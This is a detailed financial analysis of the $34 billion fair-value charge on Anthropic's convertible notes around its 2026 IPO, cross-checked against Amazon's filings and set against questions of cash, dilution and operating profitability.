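In Anthropic's IPO, the seven technology companies that bought shares alongside the public had committed $26.0 billion at the offering price, while the number of shares due under Anthropic's convertible notes was fixed. Cape Fear Advisors compared the final price of $83 with $74, the midpoint of the range. The higher price gave the seven buyers 38 million fewer shares for the same money and made the shares due under the notes worth $16.6 billion more.

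Many notes combine the two arrangements. Pellam's note delivered a fixed dollar amount of shares below its $4 cap and a fixed number of shares above it. A note can also become a claim on a known number of shares if a funding round sets the conversion price but the holder doesn't convert immediately. Later increases in the value of those shares can then produce large charges. A $34 billion charge therefore implies that Anthropic's investors had locked in a number of shares, or at least a maximum price, before much of the increase in value.

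### Estimating fair value without a market price

ASC 820, the accounting standard for measuring fair value, defines the fair value of a liability as the price the company would have to pay another party to take it over in an orderly transaction. The standard ranks the evidence for that price in three levels. Level 1 is quoted prices for identical items in an active market, Level 2 is other observable evidence, such as interest rates, and Level 3 is important inputs that outsiders cannot observe. Stout, a valuation firm, places the inputs for convertible notes in Levels 2 and 3.

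For a private company, the natural starting point is the share price in the latest funding round, because investors negotiated and paid it. A valuer then adjusts for what has happened since. The shares sold in the round may also carry better rights than the shares the note will convert into. Preferred stock, for example, has priority over common stock, so its price can overstate the value of a common share. The difference shrinks as an IPO approaches, since preferred stock usually converts into common stock when the company goes public.

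The valuer next has to consider what could happen to the note. One common method lists possible outcomes, estimates what the holder would receive in each, and weights the amounts by probability. For Tarnwell's note at the end of the first year, the estimate might look like this:

| Outcome in a year's time | Value of the note's shares, $ billion | Probability | Weighted value, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
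| IPO at a value of $240 billion | 4.0 | 50% | 2.000 |
| No IPO, value still $180 billion | 3.0 | 35% | 1.050 |
| Setback, value falls to $90 billion | 1.5 | 15% | 0.225 |
| **Total** | | 100% | **3.275** |

The valuer discounts that money because the holder would have to wait a year for it and the outcome is uncertain. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $3.275 billion in a year is worth $2.98 billion today, close to the $3 billion in the simple example. If the valuer raises the chance of an IPO to 70 percent and lowers the chance of no IPO to 15 percent, the note is worth $3.16 billion, and the charge grows by about $180 million even though nobody has bought or sold a share.

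Valuers can also separate the note into a loan and an option and value each with its own model. Stout calls the ordinary bond the "host contract" and describes the right to acquire shares as a call option. Whichever method valuers use, they normally check at the start that it reproduces the price the investor paid. That check becomes less useful as time passes after the original deal.

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic valued its notes at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 per share, while Amazon, which held all of them, valued them at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 per share, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Both valuations were well above the split-adjusted $58.90 per share that investors had paid in Anthropic's latest funding round, in May and June. Amazon disclosed that its inputs included "anticipated securities offerings", so the coming IPO probably explains part of the increase.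 Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for the size of the $15.7 billion gap between the two valuations.

The third-quarter charge suggests how Anthropic's own valuation method changed. Spread over 1.84 billion shares, the $21.94 billion charge comes to about $11.92 a share. Subtracting that from $70.91 leaves about $59, almost exactly the price in the latest round. Anthropic therefore seems to have valued the notes close to the round price at the end of June and then about 20 percent above it, with no new round in between. The calculation is approximate because the charge also covers derivative liabilities.

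The IPO price of $83 was above both estimates, which suggests that Anthropic's September figure was not inflated. It doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong, since seven weeks had passed and investors had new information.

Companies must publish a table showing how their Level 3 balances changed during the year. *5. Fair Value Measurements*, a note from another company's 2025 accounts, shows that the company invested $25.0 million in a convertible note, recorded a loss of $0.3 million on it, and ended the year with a balance of $24.7 million. Anthropic's equivalent table should separate money received for new notes from increases in the value of existing ones.

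Auditors test these estimates, but the S-1 may contain little about how hard that was. American audit reports list the areas that required especially difficult judgment as "critical audit matters." Cape Fear Advisors expects Level 3 valuations to be among Anthropic's hardest areas, but notes that critical audit matters first appear in a new public company's annual report, not in its IPO filing. Anthropic's first annual report should follow in 2027.

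### The company's own credit risk

The fair value of a debt depends partly on whether investors expect the borrower to repay it. Suppose lenders begin to doubt Tarnwell's finances, and the note loses $100 million of its value for that reason alone. Tarnwell's liability shrinks by the same amount. If Tarnwell counted that decrease in net income, it would report a gain because its own credit had worsened.

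Under the fair value option, companies therefore report this part of the change in other comprehensive income, a separate statement of gains and losses excluded from net income. Tarnwell would debit the note by $100 million and credit other comprehensive income by the same amount. If it later settled the note, it would move any accumulated gain or loss of this kind into net income.

The treatment differs when the company has split off the conversion right as a derivative. Stout notes that credit risk still affects the derivative's value, but the company leaves that effect in earnings rather than reporting it separately.

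Credit risk should matter little for a note like Anthropic's. Its notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and a fair value about 21 times that in September 2026, so the holders' return depended almost entirely on the value of the shares rather than repayment of the loan.

### Preferred stock under American and international rules

Preferred stock can gain as much value as a convertible note, but under US accounting rules the gain usually produces no charge. Ordinary venture-capital preferred stock has no fixed repayment date, so it is not a liability under ASC 480. The company usually doesn't have to account for the conversion right separately either, because the right and the preferred stock both depend on the value of the company.

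If holders can demand their money back after an event the company cannot fully control, such as a takeover, SEC rules require the company to show the stock between liabilities and permanent equity, as temporary or mezzanine equity. If repayment becomes probable, the company adjusts the stock's recorded value towards the repayment amount, but the adjustment goes directly to equity and does not affect net income.

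There are exceptions. An older bulletin on the legal publishing site Mondaq warns that companies must sometimes separate a conversion feature from preferred stock, as well as from debt, and record changes in the feature's value in net income. Preferred stock that a company must redeem on a fixed date is a liability from the start.

An investor can record a gain on ordinary preferred stock while the company that issued it records nothing. Cape Fear Advisors did not account for this in July 2026, before Anthropic's accounts were public, when it wrote that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge" and expected Amazon's $12.3 billion increase, most of it from preferred stock, to have a counterpart in Anthropic's results. Its reasoning works for notes at fair value, but even then the two companies' net incomes don't mirror each other, because Amazon records its gains in other comprehensive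 income while Anthropic charges its losses to earnings.

International Financial Reporting Standards, which companies in most other large economies use, can lead to a different result. They generally treat an instrument as a liability if the company could be forced to pay cash by an event beyond its control. A conversion right counts as equity only if it exchanges a fixed number of shares for a fixed amount of money. Venture-capital preferred stock often fails one or both tests, because it may be redeemable and its conversion terms can change if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Companies then often carry the whole instrument at fair value and record most changes in that value in profit or loss.

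Before its 2018 IPO in Hong Kong, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi reported a net loss of about 44 billion yuan for 2017 under international accounting rules. It had made an operating profit of about 12 billion yuan, but took a charge of about 54 billion yuan because its preferred shares had risen in value. Under the same rules, the rising value of Anthropic's preferred stock could have made its 2025 net loss considerably larger than $42 billion.

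## Finding the financing behind the charge and checking its size

Anthropic recorded a loss when its convertible notes rose in value, and the noteholders gained about the same amount. The main holder was Amazon, which also sells Anthropic computing capacity through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). As a listed company, Amazon regularly reports the value of its notes, so its filings can be used to check the $34 billion charge without relying on the leaked draft.

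### Who held the notes

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's notes in stages. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, the company invested $5.3 billion between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth. The notes that converted before the IPO became nonvoting preferred stock, which gave Amazon a share of Anthropic's growth.

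Google, another large backer, seems to have held mainly shares. In June, Fortune (2026) cited court documents that put its stake at roughly 14 percent "in straight equity", with a contractual cap. Anthropic records no charge when ordinary equity rises in value. Google or others may also have held notes at some point in 2025, but according to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon held all the remaining notes by 30 September 2026.

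The conversion terms are only partly public. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices. SEC rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial.

In September 2026 the remaining notes had a principal of $6.2 billion and carried rights to 1.84 billion shares, which works out to an average price of about $3.37 a share. Investors in the May 2026 funding round paid $58.90. The price probably varies widely between notes, since Amazon bought its first notes when Anthropic was worth far less than in late 2025.

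The charge also covers derivative liabilities and other financing instruments, but Sacra gives no separate amounts for them. Promises of future funding are one possible source, if they give an investor the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Rijo mentions an agreement that lets Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The agreement's pricing terms determine whether it contains such a right.

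### Debts that are easy to confuse with the notes

Under the largest financing agreement among the exhibits, Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, agrees to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a quarterly fee, for which Broadcom accepts notes instead of cash. According to Rijo, the agreement rules out any cash payment to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the principal every quarter instead of paying it.

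The Broadcom notes cannot have contributed to the 2025 charge, because the agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. They also do not appear to be convertible. Their 9 percent return is what a lender might want from an ordinary loan, whereas Amazon's return comes almost entirely from the right to acquire shares. If Amazon held every convertible note in September 2026, any Broadcom notes outstanding at that date were not convertible. This evidence is indirect, and Amazon's holdings are of little help if Anthropic had not yet issued any Broadcom notes by then. The full agreement, Exhibit 4.4 to the S-1, would show whether the notes are convertible.

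The Broadcom notes also account for little of the unidentified $7.7 billion in Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026. Even if Anthropic had issued all $42 billion of the notes on the first day, three months of interest would have come to about $0.9 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors describes another debt, of about $35 billion, owed by a separate company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Anthropic pays to use the chips, and a rise in its share price does not change what the chips' owner owes its lenders.

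Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter explains that Anthropic can draw on this facility as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic would have issued convertible notes for any cash it drew before an IPO. The companies made this arrangement after 31 March 2026, so it did not affect the 2025 loss either.

### The valuations behind the rise

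Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026. Its revenue was growing even faster. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces the company's annualised revenue from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. The funding rounds and the IPO gave these values:

| Date | Event | Valuation, $ billion | Share price relative to previous event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
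| March 2025 | Funding round | 61.5 | – |
| September 2025 | Series F round | 183 | about 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | Series G round | 380 | about 1.9 times |
| May 2026 | Series H round | 965 | about 2.4 times |
| November 2026 | IPO | about 1,500 | about 1.4 times |

For the funding rounds, the last column leaves out the new money. For example, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. So the existing shares were worth $170 billion, about 2.8 times the March valuation. These ratios are slightly too high if Anthropic issued other shares between rounds, for example to employees.

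Amazon's accounts support the ratios for 2026. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by 83 percent after the February round, a little less than the table suggests. It held $32.0 billion of the stock at the end of March and bought another $5.0 billion soon afterwards. If it paid the February price for the new shares, the May round should have added $50.6 billion. Amazon recorded a further increase of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to its filing as quoted by AllMind.

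The final figure comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The roughly 13 billion shares outstanding after the IPO were worth only about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, though valuations often also include shares that a company has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees and noteholders. Dividing the May valuation by that round's share price gives about 16.4 billion shares. Adding the 1.4 billion new shares that Anthropic sold in November brings the total to 17.8 billion, worth $1.48 trillion at $83.

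Working backwards through the table from $58.90 gives a share price of roughly $5 in March 2025. The notes' average conversion price is lower, at $3.37. The terms for most of the rights to shares therefore seem to have been agreed before the steepest part of the rise, as they must have been for the charge to be this large.

### Testing the $34 billion

Amazon valued its notes at about $13.8 billion at the end of 2024 and $45.8 billion at the end of 2025. The difference is $32.0 billion, close to Anthropic's charge, but the comparison is not yet a fair one. Amazon bought more notes during the year, which raised the balance without any gain. It also converted some notes into preferred stock, which lowered the balance without any loss. Correcting for both gives the actual gain:

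| Amazon's notes in 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Value on 31 December 2025 | 45.8 |
| Value on 31 December 2024 | −13.8 |
| Cash paid for new notes | −2.7 |
| Value of notes that converted | +7.3 |
| **Gain during the year** | **36.6** |

Amazon doesn't state the $7.3 billion directly, but other figures in its accounts imply it. At the end of 2025 the remaining notes were worth $45.8 billion, including $39.5 billion of gains, so they had cost $6.3 billion. Amazon had paid $8.0 billion for all its notes, so the converted ones had cost $1.7 billion. Adding the $5.6 billion of gains they carried when they converted gives $7.3 billion.

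Amazon's holding of preferred stock gives a second estimate. It was worth $14.8 billion at the end of the year, including a $7.2 billion increase after conversion, so the remaining $7.6 billion should be the value of the converted notes. Using this number instead would raise the gain to $36.9 billion.

Amazon's gain was thus about 8 percent larger than Anthropic's charge of roughly $34 billion, which is close for two companies separately estimating the value of an unlisted investment. A serious error in the reported charge, such as a misplaced decimal point or a figure for the wrong period, is therefore unlikely, but the comparison is too rough to confirm the charge to the nearest billion.

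Anthropic's charge is smaller than Amazon's gain, which is a little surprising. It should be larger if other investors also held notes or if derivative liabilities became more expensive. The likeliest explanation is that the two companies valued the same notes differently, as they did in September 2026.

Anthropic's later charges suggest that it also had the lower estimate at the end of 2025. Its notes were worth $130.5 billion on 30 September 2026, after $94.3 billion of charges in nine months. Notes worth about $4.9 billion converted in the first quarter. Subtracting the charges and adding back the converted notes gives about $41.1 billion at the start of the year. The same calculation for 2025, with a $34 billion charge, gives about $11.7 billion at the end of 2024.

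| Value of the notes, $ billion | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic's value as a share of Amazon's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | 13.8 | about 11.7 | 85% |
| 31 December 2025 | 45.8 | about 41.1 | 90% |
| 30 September 2026 | 146.2 | 130.5 | 89% |

Only the last of Anthropic's three values was reported. The other two assume that Amazon held all the notes throughout and that the charges came from those notes alone. If derivative liabilities caused part of the 2026 charges, Anthropic's value for the notes at the end of 2025 would have been higher than $41.1 billion. Still, the results fit a plausible pattern in which Anthropic consistently valued the notes 10 to 15 percent lower than Amazon did, which would put its 2025 charge near $34 billion.

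### The February price in the December accounts

Anthropic's last funding round before the end of 2025 valued it at $183 billion. Amazon's accounts show that this valuation is too low to explain the year's gain.

Amazon raised the value of its existing preferred stock by $12.3 billion, or 83 percent, when the February 2026 round set a new price. Its notes gained only about $1.3 billion, or 3 percent, in the same quarter. Both holdings depend on the value of Anthropic's shares, so Amazon must have already included most of the February increase in the notes' value by 31 December.

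The accounting rules allow this difference. Amazon changes the recorded value of the preferred stock only when it observes a new price for a similar share or when the investment loses value. But it has to estimate the notes' fair value at every reporting date, and it was already taking expected funding rounds into account.

At the September 2025 share price, Amazon's notes would have been worth about $25 billion at year-end instead of $45.8 billion, and its gain for 2025 would have been about $16 billion instead of $36.6 billion. Anthropic's $34 billion charge was more than twice that $16 billion, so Anthropic must also have anticipated a higher price.

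More than half of the 2025 charge may therefore reflect a price that investors did not pay until February 2026. The December estimates were not excessive, since the February round closed at about the price they implied. But calculating the charge from the $183 billion valuation gives a figure that is far too low.

### Where Amazon records its gains

Only part of Amazon's gain appears in its net income. It classifies the notes as available-for-sale debt securities and records changes in their value in other comprehensive income, outside net income. When a note converts, the gain that has built up on it moves into net income. Gains on preferred stock go into net income as soon as Amazon observes a new price. The result for 2025, before tax, was:

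| $ billion | In net income | Outside net income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the value of the notes | – | 36.6 |
| Earlier and current gains on notes that converted | 5.6 | −5.6 |
| Rise in the value of preferred stock | 7.2 | – |
| **Total** | **12.8** | **31.0** |

The $12.8 billion gain in Amazon's net income is not comparable to Anthropic's $34 billion charge. The $7.2 billion gain on preferred stock has no counterpart in the charge, and part of the other $5.6 billion had built up before 2025.

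Tax can cause another mismatch. Amazon reports amounts after tax in its statement of comprehensive income but before tax in its breakdown of other income, so the conversion in the first quarter of 2026 appears as about $3.3 billion in the statement and $4.5 billion in the breakdown.

Amazon's net income can be a misleading guide to Anthropic's charges, as the third quarter of 2026 shows. Amazon's profit fell 2.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic it had recorded a year earlier. Yet Anthropic recorded a $21.9 billion charge that quarter, mostly on notes that Amazon held. No new funding round had raised the value of Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic, and the gain on the notes stayed outside net income.

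### How large Amazon's holding has become

The conversions also explain why the value of Amazon's notes fell in early 2026 while Anthropic was becoming more valuable:

| Date | Notes, $ billion | Preferred stock, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | 13.8 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 45.8 | 14.8 |
| 31 March 2026 | 42.2 | 32.0 |
| 30 September 2026 | 146.2 | about 87.5 |

In the first quarter of 2026, notes worth about $4.9 billion became preferred stock. This conversion and the $12.3 billion price increase account for the preferred stock's entire rise from $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion. The September figure is an estimate that adds the $5.0 billion purchase and the $50.5 billion second-quarter increase to the March balance.

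On these figures, Amazon had paid $13 billion for investments worth about $234 billion. In June, Fortune had reported estimates of $135 billion to $160 billion, or a percentage stake in "the mid-to-high teens."

The IPO filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's percentage cannot include all the shares its notes could convert into. It amounts to about 1.93 billion shares, and the notes alone carried rights to 1.84 billion, which would leave almost none for Amazon's large holding of preferred stock. If Amazon converted everything, it would own a little under a quarter of Anthropic.

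### What has become of the notes

Some of Amazon's notes converted before the IPO, in three batches in the first and third quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Amazon had paid about $2.1 billion for those notes, out of the original $8.0 billion. It had paid about $5.9 billion for the notes that remained at the end of March. That is close to the $6.2 billion of principal outstanding in September, so there was probably no large conversion in between.

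Anthropic's Class A shares have traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November 2026. The public offering brought Anthropic about $91.6 billion before fees. Seven technology companies, including Broadcom but not Amazon, bought shares alongside the public.

About 16 percent of the notes' share rights were due to convert at the IPO, and these were worth $24.3 billion at the offer price. The rest stayed in rollover notes and were worth about $128 billion.

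A limit on Amazon's ownership might explain why so much of its investment stayed in notes. Rijo reports that the exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. But the IPO filing lists a 14.7 percent stake, so the cap must either allow exceptions or use a different measure of ownership.

Mowshowitz describes the notes as "already de facto converted". This reasonably describes their economics, since no holder would choose repayment of about $6 billion over shares worth more than $100 billion. But the rollover notes are still a liability, so the description doesn't fit their legal form or accounting.

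The next remeasurement date is 31 December 2026. If Anthropic's shares end the year at $83, the charge for the fourth quarter will be about $22 billion, including the final increase on the notes that converted at the IPO. Amazon should also move its gain on the converted notes into net income that quarter. At $83 a share, the gain would be roughly $23 billion before tax, most of which Amazon had already recorded outside net income.

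Amazon's $20 billion facility should not add to Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes now that the company is listed, because Amazon will receive common stock for any money Anthropic draws. The facility runs for 30 months after the IPO.

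## Judging whether the charge is a real cost

The $34 billion charge took no cash out of Anthropic. It measured a gain to the noteholders that the other owners would have kept if Anthropic had borrowed the same money through an ordinary loan. People who disagree about whether the charge is "real" are often asking different questions, some about Anthropic's cash or business and others about its shareholders.

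### The case for setting the charge aside

Mowshowitz, writing about the first half of 2026, argues that Anthropic is profitable, that its operations bring in cash, and that its huge reported loss came from the rising value of its own stock. The technology site The Register similarly described the half-year charge as "not money it actually spent", in a passage Tsai quotes. The same reasoning applies to the 2025 charge.

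The argument about cash is correct. Even if the noteholders preferred repayment to shares, the $6.2 billion of principal outstanding in September 2026 was less than 5 percent of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

The charge also differs from an ordinary cost because a rival that had issued the same notes and then stagnated would have reported a smaller loss.

The charge came from revaluing Amazon's convertible financing, most of which Anthropic had received before 2025. Unlike salaries or rent, it did not pay for anything the company used that year.

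This last argument matters more than the one about cash, because a non-cash expense can still be a real cost. If a company paid its entire staff in shares, accountants would still record the value of those shares as an operating expense, because the company received work in exchange.

The rollover notes can still produce more charges, although Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted.

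### What the notes cost the other owners

The first argument against setting the charge aside concerns the shareholders. Pellam, the invented software company, raised $4 million through a note that converts into one million shares. Its other owners hold five million shares, including the founder's one million. Suppose a share was worth $4 when Pellam issued the note and $10 a year later.

Pellam could instead have sold one million new shares at $4, or taken out an ordinary loan. In each case, we assume that the company is worth $60 million at the end of the year, before subtracting what it owes its investors and lenders, and we ignore interest on the loan.

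| How Pellam raises $4 million | Investor's ownership | Value of investor's claim, $ million | Value of other owners' shares, $ million | Value of founder's shares, $ million | Fair-value charge, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convertible note | 16.7% after conversion | 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 6 |
| Sale of shares at $4 | 16.7% | 10 | 50 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary loan | none | 4 | 56 | 11.2 | 0 |

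The note leaves the other owners $6 million worse off than the loan would have. The charge is also $6 million, so the accounts correctly measure a real cost to them.

But selling shares would have cost them the same $6 million without producing any charge. The best argument against reading too much into Anthropic's net loss is that two companies can give away the same stake on the same terms, and only the one that used notes will report a loss.

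The income statement also leaves out the other owners' $30 million gain. Their five million shares were worth $20 million at the start of the year and $50 million at the end. Pellam recorded only the noteholder's $6 million gain, which it counted as a loss.

In a bad year, the note costs the other owners more than a sale of shares would have. If Pellam were worth $6 million, the noteholder would ask for the $4 million back and leave the others with $2 million. An investor who had bought shares instead would own a sixth of the company, worth $1 million, and the others would have $5 million. Pellam would report no fair-value charge, because the note would still be worth about the $4 million the noteholder paid.

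### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's notes carried rights to 1.84 billion shares, worth about $153 billion at the IPO price. If the notes had been ordinary loans, Anthropic would have owed about $6 billion, and the other owners would have had roughly $147 billion more. That is around $9 for each of the approximately 16 billion other shares, including those promised to employees. An early employee's share would have been worth about $92 instead of $83.

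Anthropic probably could not have borrowed billions of dollars on ordinary terms and grown just as fast, though that calculation assumes it could. Amazon bought its first Anthropic notes in the second half of 2023, a year in which Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Few lenders would have accepted that risk without a share of the growth.

Selling shares was the more realistic alternative, and it would also have given Amazon a large stake. The notes cost the other owners extra only if Amazon got a lower price than a buyer of shares would have paid at the time, or if its right to repayment was worth something. Outsiders can't calculate the extra cost because Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in its exhibits, as Rijo reports.

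Most of the dilution therefore dates from when the companies agreed on the terms. The later charges measured how much those terms turned out to be worth. A founder can reasonably regret the terms, just as someone who sold a tenth of a company in 2023 might regret the price, but such regret isn't evidence that the company was losing money in 2025.

The charges for 2025 are in the past for people who bought shares in the IPO, but the rollover notes could still dilute their stakes. Converting the notes would add about 1.55 billion shares to the roughly 13 billion outstanding after the offering, which would reduce a 1 percent stake to about 0.9 percent.

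An investor estimating what a share is worth should count the notes once. The investor can either subtract the notes' value from the company's value and divide by the shares already outstanding, or divide the company's full value by a share count that includes the shares the notes convert into. Doing both would understate the value of a share by about a tenth, and doing neither would overstate it by about as much.

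The loss per share in the income statement is little help here because, under American accounting rules, companies leave out potential shares if including them would reduce the loss per share. They list the omitted shares in a note to the accounts.

Converting the rollover notes may also reduce other shareholders' portion of Anthropic's value without immediately reducing their votes. This will happen if the notes become nonvoting stock, as the notes that Amazon converted before the IPO did. According to the cover of Anthropic's amended S-1, Class N shares, which business partners mainly hold, have the same rights as Class A shares except for voting and conversion. Class N shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters but no claim on the company's value.

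### Choosing a measure for each question

A reader may want to know whether Anthropic can pay its bills, whether its business earns money, or who owns the increase in its value. Each question needs different figures:

| Question | What to look at | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can Anthropic pay its bills? | Cash, cash flow from operations and committed payments | $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at year-end | $131.9 billion at the end of September; operations brought in $6.6 billion |
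| Does the business earn money? | Operating result | Loss of $8.06 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| Who owns the gain in value? | Share count, including shares due on conversion, and the value of the notes | Notes worth $45.8 billion at year-end, by Amazon's estimate | Notes covering 1.84 billion shares, about a tenth of the total |

The net loss answers none of these questions well, because it adds the noteholders' gain to the result of running the business.

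### Can Anthropic pay its bills?

Anthropic's operations used only about $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. Treating the $42 billion net loss as a year's spending would wrongly imply that the $20.28 billion the company held at the end of 2025 would last less than six months.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 and brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, the first time the figure had been positive. Tully found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus equipment purchases).

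Anthropic had this inflow despite an operating loss of $693 million. About $2.3 billion of its operating expenses were for employee shares and non-cash donations, which used no cash. About another $2.3 billion came from other differences between the accounts and the bank balance. These typically include advance payments from customers, expenses that suppliers have not yet billed, and interest earned on cash, but the published summaries don't break the amount down. Some of it may be temporary, since Anthropic has to pay its suppliers eventually.

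Cash flow can also overstate the performance of a company that pays suppliers with debt. Any equipment fees that Anthropic pays with Broadcom notes are a cost to the business but do not reduce its cash until it repays the notes.

Most of Anthropic's money came from investors. On 30 September 2026, the company had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, according to Sacra. The IPO and the accompanying sale to technology companies raised about $118 billion more before fees.

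Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. It could pay the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months from the cash it already had, but its ability to pay over the longer term is less certain. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of a little under $40 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

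Anthropic can't easily cut this spending if sales disappoint. Tully examined seven large contracts in the original S-1, together worth $630 billion, and found that 70 percent of that amount was non-cancellable, so Anthropic would have to pay it whether or not it used the computers. These future payments matter much more to Anthropic's solvency than the fair-value charge does, and the net loss for 2025 includes none of them.

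### Does the business earn money?

The operating result is the best starting point. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. For the first half of 2026, the adjusted result was a profit of $1.6 billion, or about 10 percent of revenue.

Neither exclusion has anything to do with the convertible notes. The ordinary operating result already leaves out the fair-value charge, and the adjusted figure also removes some of the costs of running the company. Multiplying the published adjusted margins by revenue gives approximate quarterly results:

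| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result, $ billion | Adjusted margin | Adjusted result, $ billion | Expenses left out, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | 4.731 | −1.667 | −13% | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| April–June | 11.555 | 0.974 | 19% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| July–September | 16.956 | −0.567 | 15% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Excluding stock-based pay is harder to defend than excluding the fair-value charge, because stock-based pay compensates employees for work Anthropic uses to run its business. Engineers accept shares as part of their pay, and Anthropic would probably have to offer them more cash if it stopped granting shares. The shares also dilute existing owners.

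The charitable contributions do not pay for work or computing, so a reader who wants to know whether selling AI models is profitable has good reason to leave them out. Shareholders may still care about them, since the company is giving away something of value.

The third-quarter operating profit is about $1.4 billion if one excludes the donation matching but counts stock-based pay as an expense. This is a reasonable middle figure between the published loss and the adjusted profit of $2.5 billion.

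Mowshowitz's statement that Anthropic is profitable is therefore true of its cash flow and adjusted result for the first half of 2026, but not of its ordinary operating result, which was a loss of $693 million despite a profit in the second quarter. The measures mostly agree for 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion and its operations were still using cash at least until September.

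### Objections that remain without the charge

Some critics think Anthropic's business loses money however accountants treat the notes. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called anyone who believed the company was profitable "crazy" in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, his response to the leaked draft. He accused Anthropic of giving reporters profit figures based on methods it would not define or put in writing. He "linked" this accusation to Ed Zitron, a longtime critic of AI companies' finances, who called Anthropic's claims a "profitability swindle".

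The public S-1 answered part of this complaint. It explained what the adjusted figures exclude and reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026 under ordinary accounting rules. That was more than the $559 million Anthropic had earlier said it expected, according to Asianet Newsable. But Anthropic made an operating loss again in the next quarter.

Gruber mainly argues that Anthropic's revenue grows quickly because the company sells computing power for less than it costs. Revenue in 2025 covered only 63 percent of the compute and infrastructure bill, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The bill includes the cost of training new models, as Lorica points out, so Anthropic could have made money on every customer request to Claude and still have spent more on compute than it earned.

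The evidence became less favourable to Gruber's argument in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense, including training, in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra cautions that this ratio is not a gross margin, which is the profit left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic may still lose money on some products or on its heaviest users, but its total revenue more than covered its computing costs.

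Gruber also writes that costs were growing faster than revenue. For 2025 this was true in dollars, as operating expenses rose by about $9.3 billion and revenue by only $4.2 billion, but not in percentage terms, as revenue grew 12-fold and expenses not quite fourfold. Revenue then rose by more in dollars too. For the first nine months of 2026 it was $28.7 billion higher than for all of 2025, while operating expenses were $21.9 billion higher.

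The objection about customers has also changed but still applies. The draft showed that two customers had provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and that many large customers could leave at short notice. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than a tenth of revenue, but the five largest together provided about a quarter. Nolan adds that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

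Another concern is that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers' increased use of Claude more than made up for this.

Removing the fair-value charge does not settle any of these objections, because they concern sales, operating costs and future contracts. The charge does matter to a joke by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Gruber, that put Anthropic's proposed valuation at "-50 times 2025 losses". That multiple works only with the $42 billion net loss and a valuation of about $2.1 trillion. Dividing the same valuation by the operating loss gives a multiple of about 260, so removing the charge makes the price look more extreme.

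### OpenAI's loss for the same year

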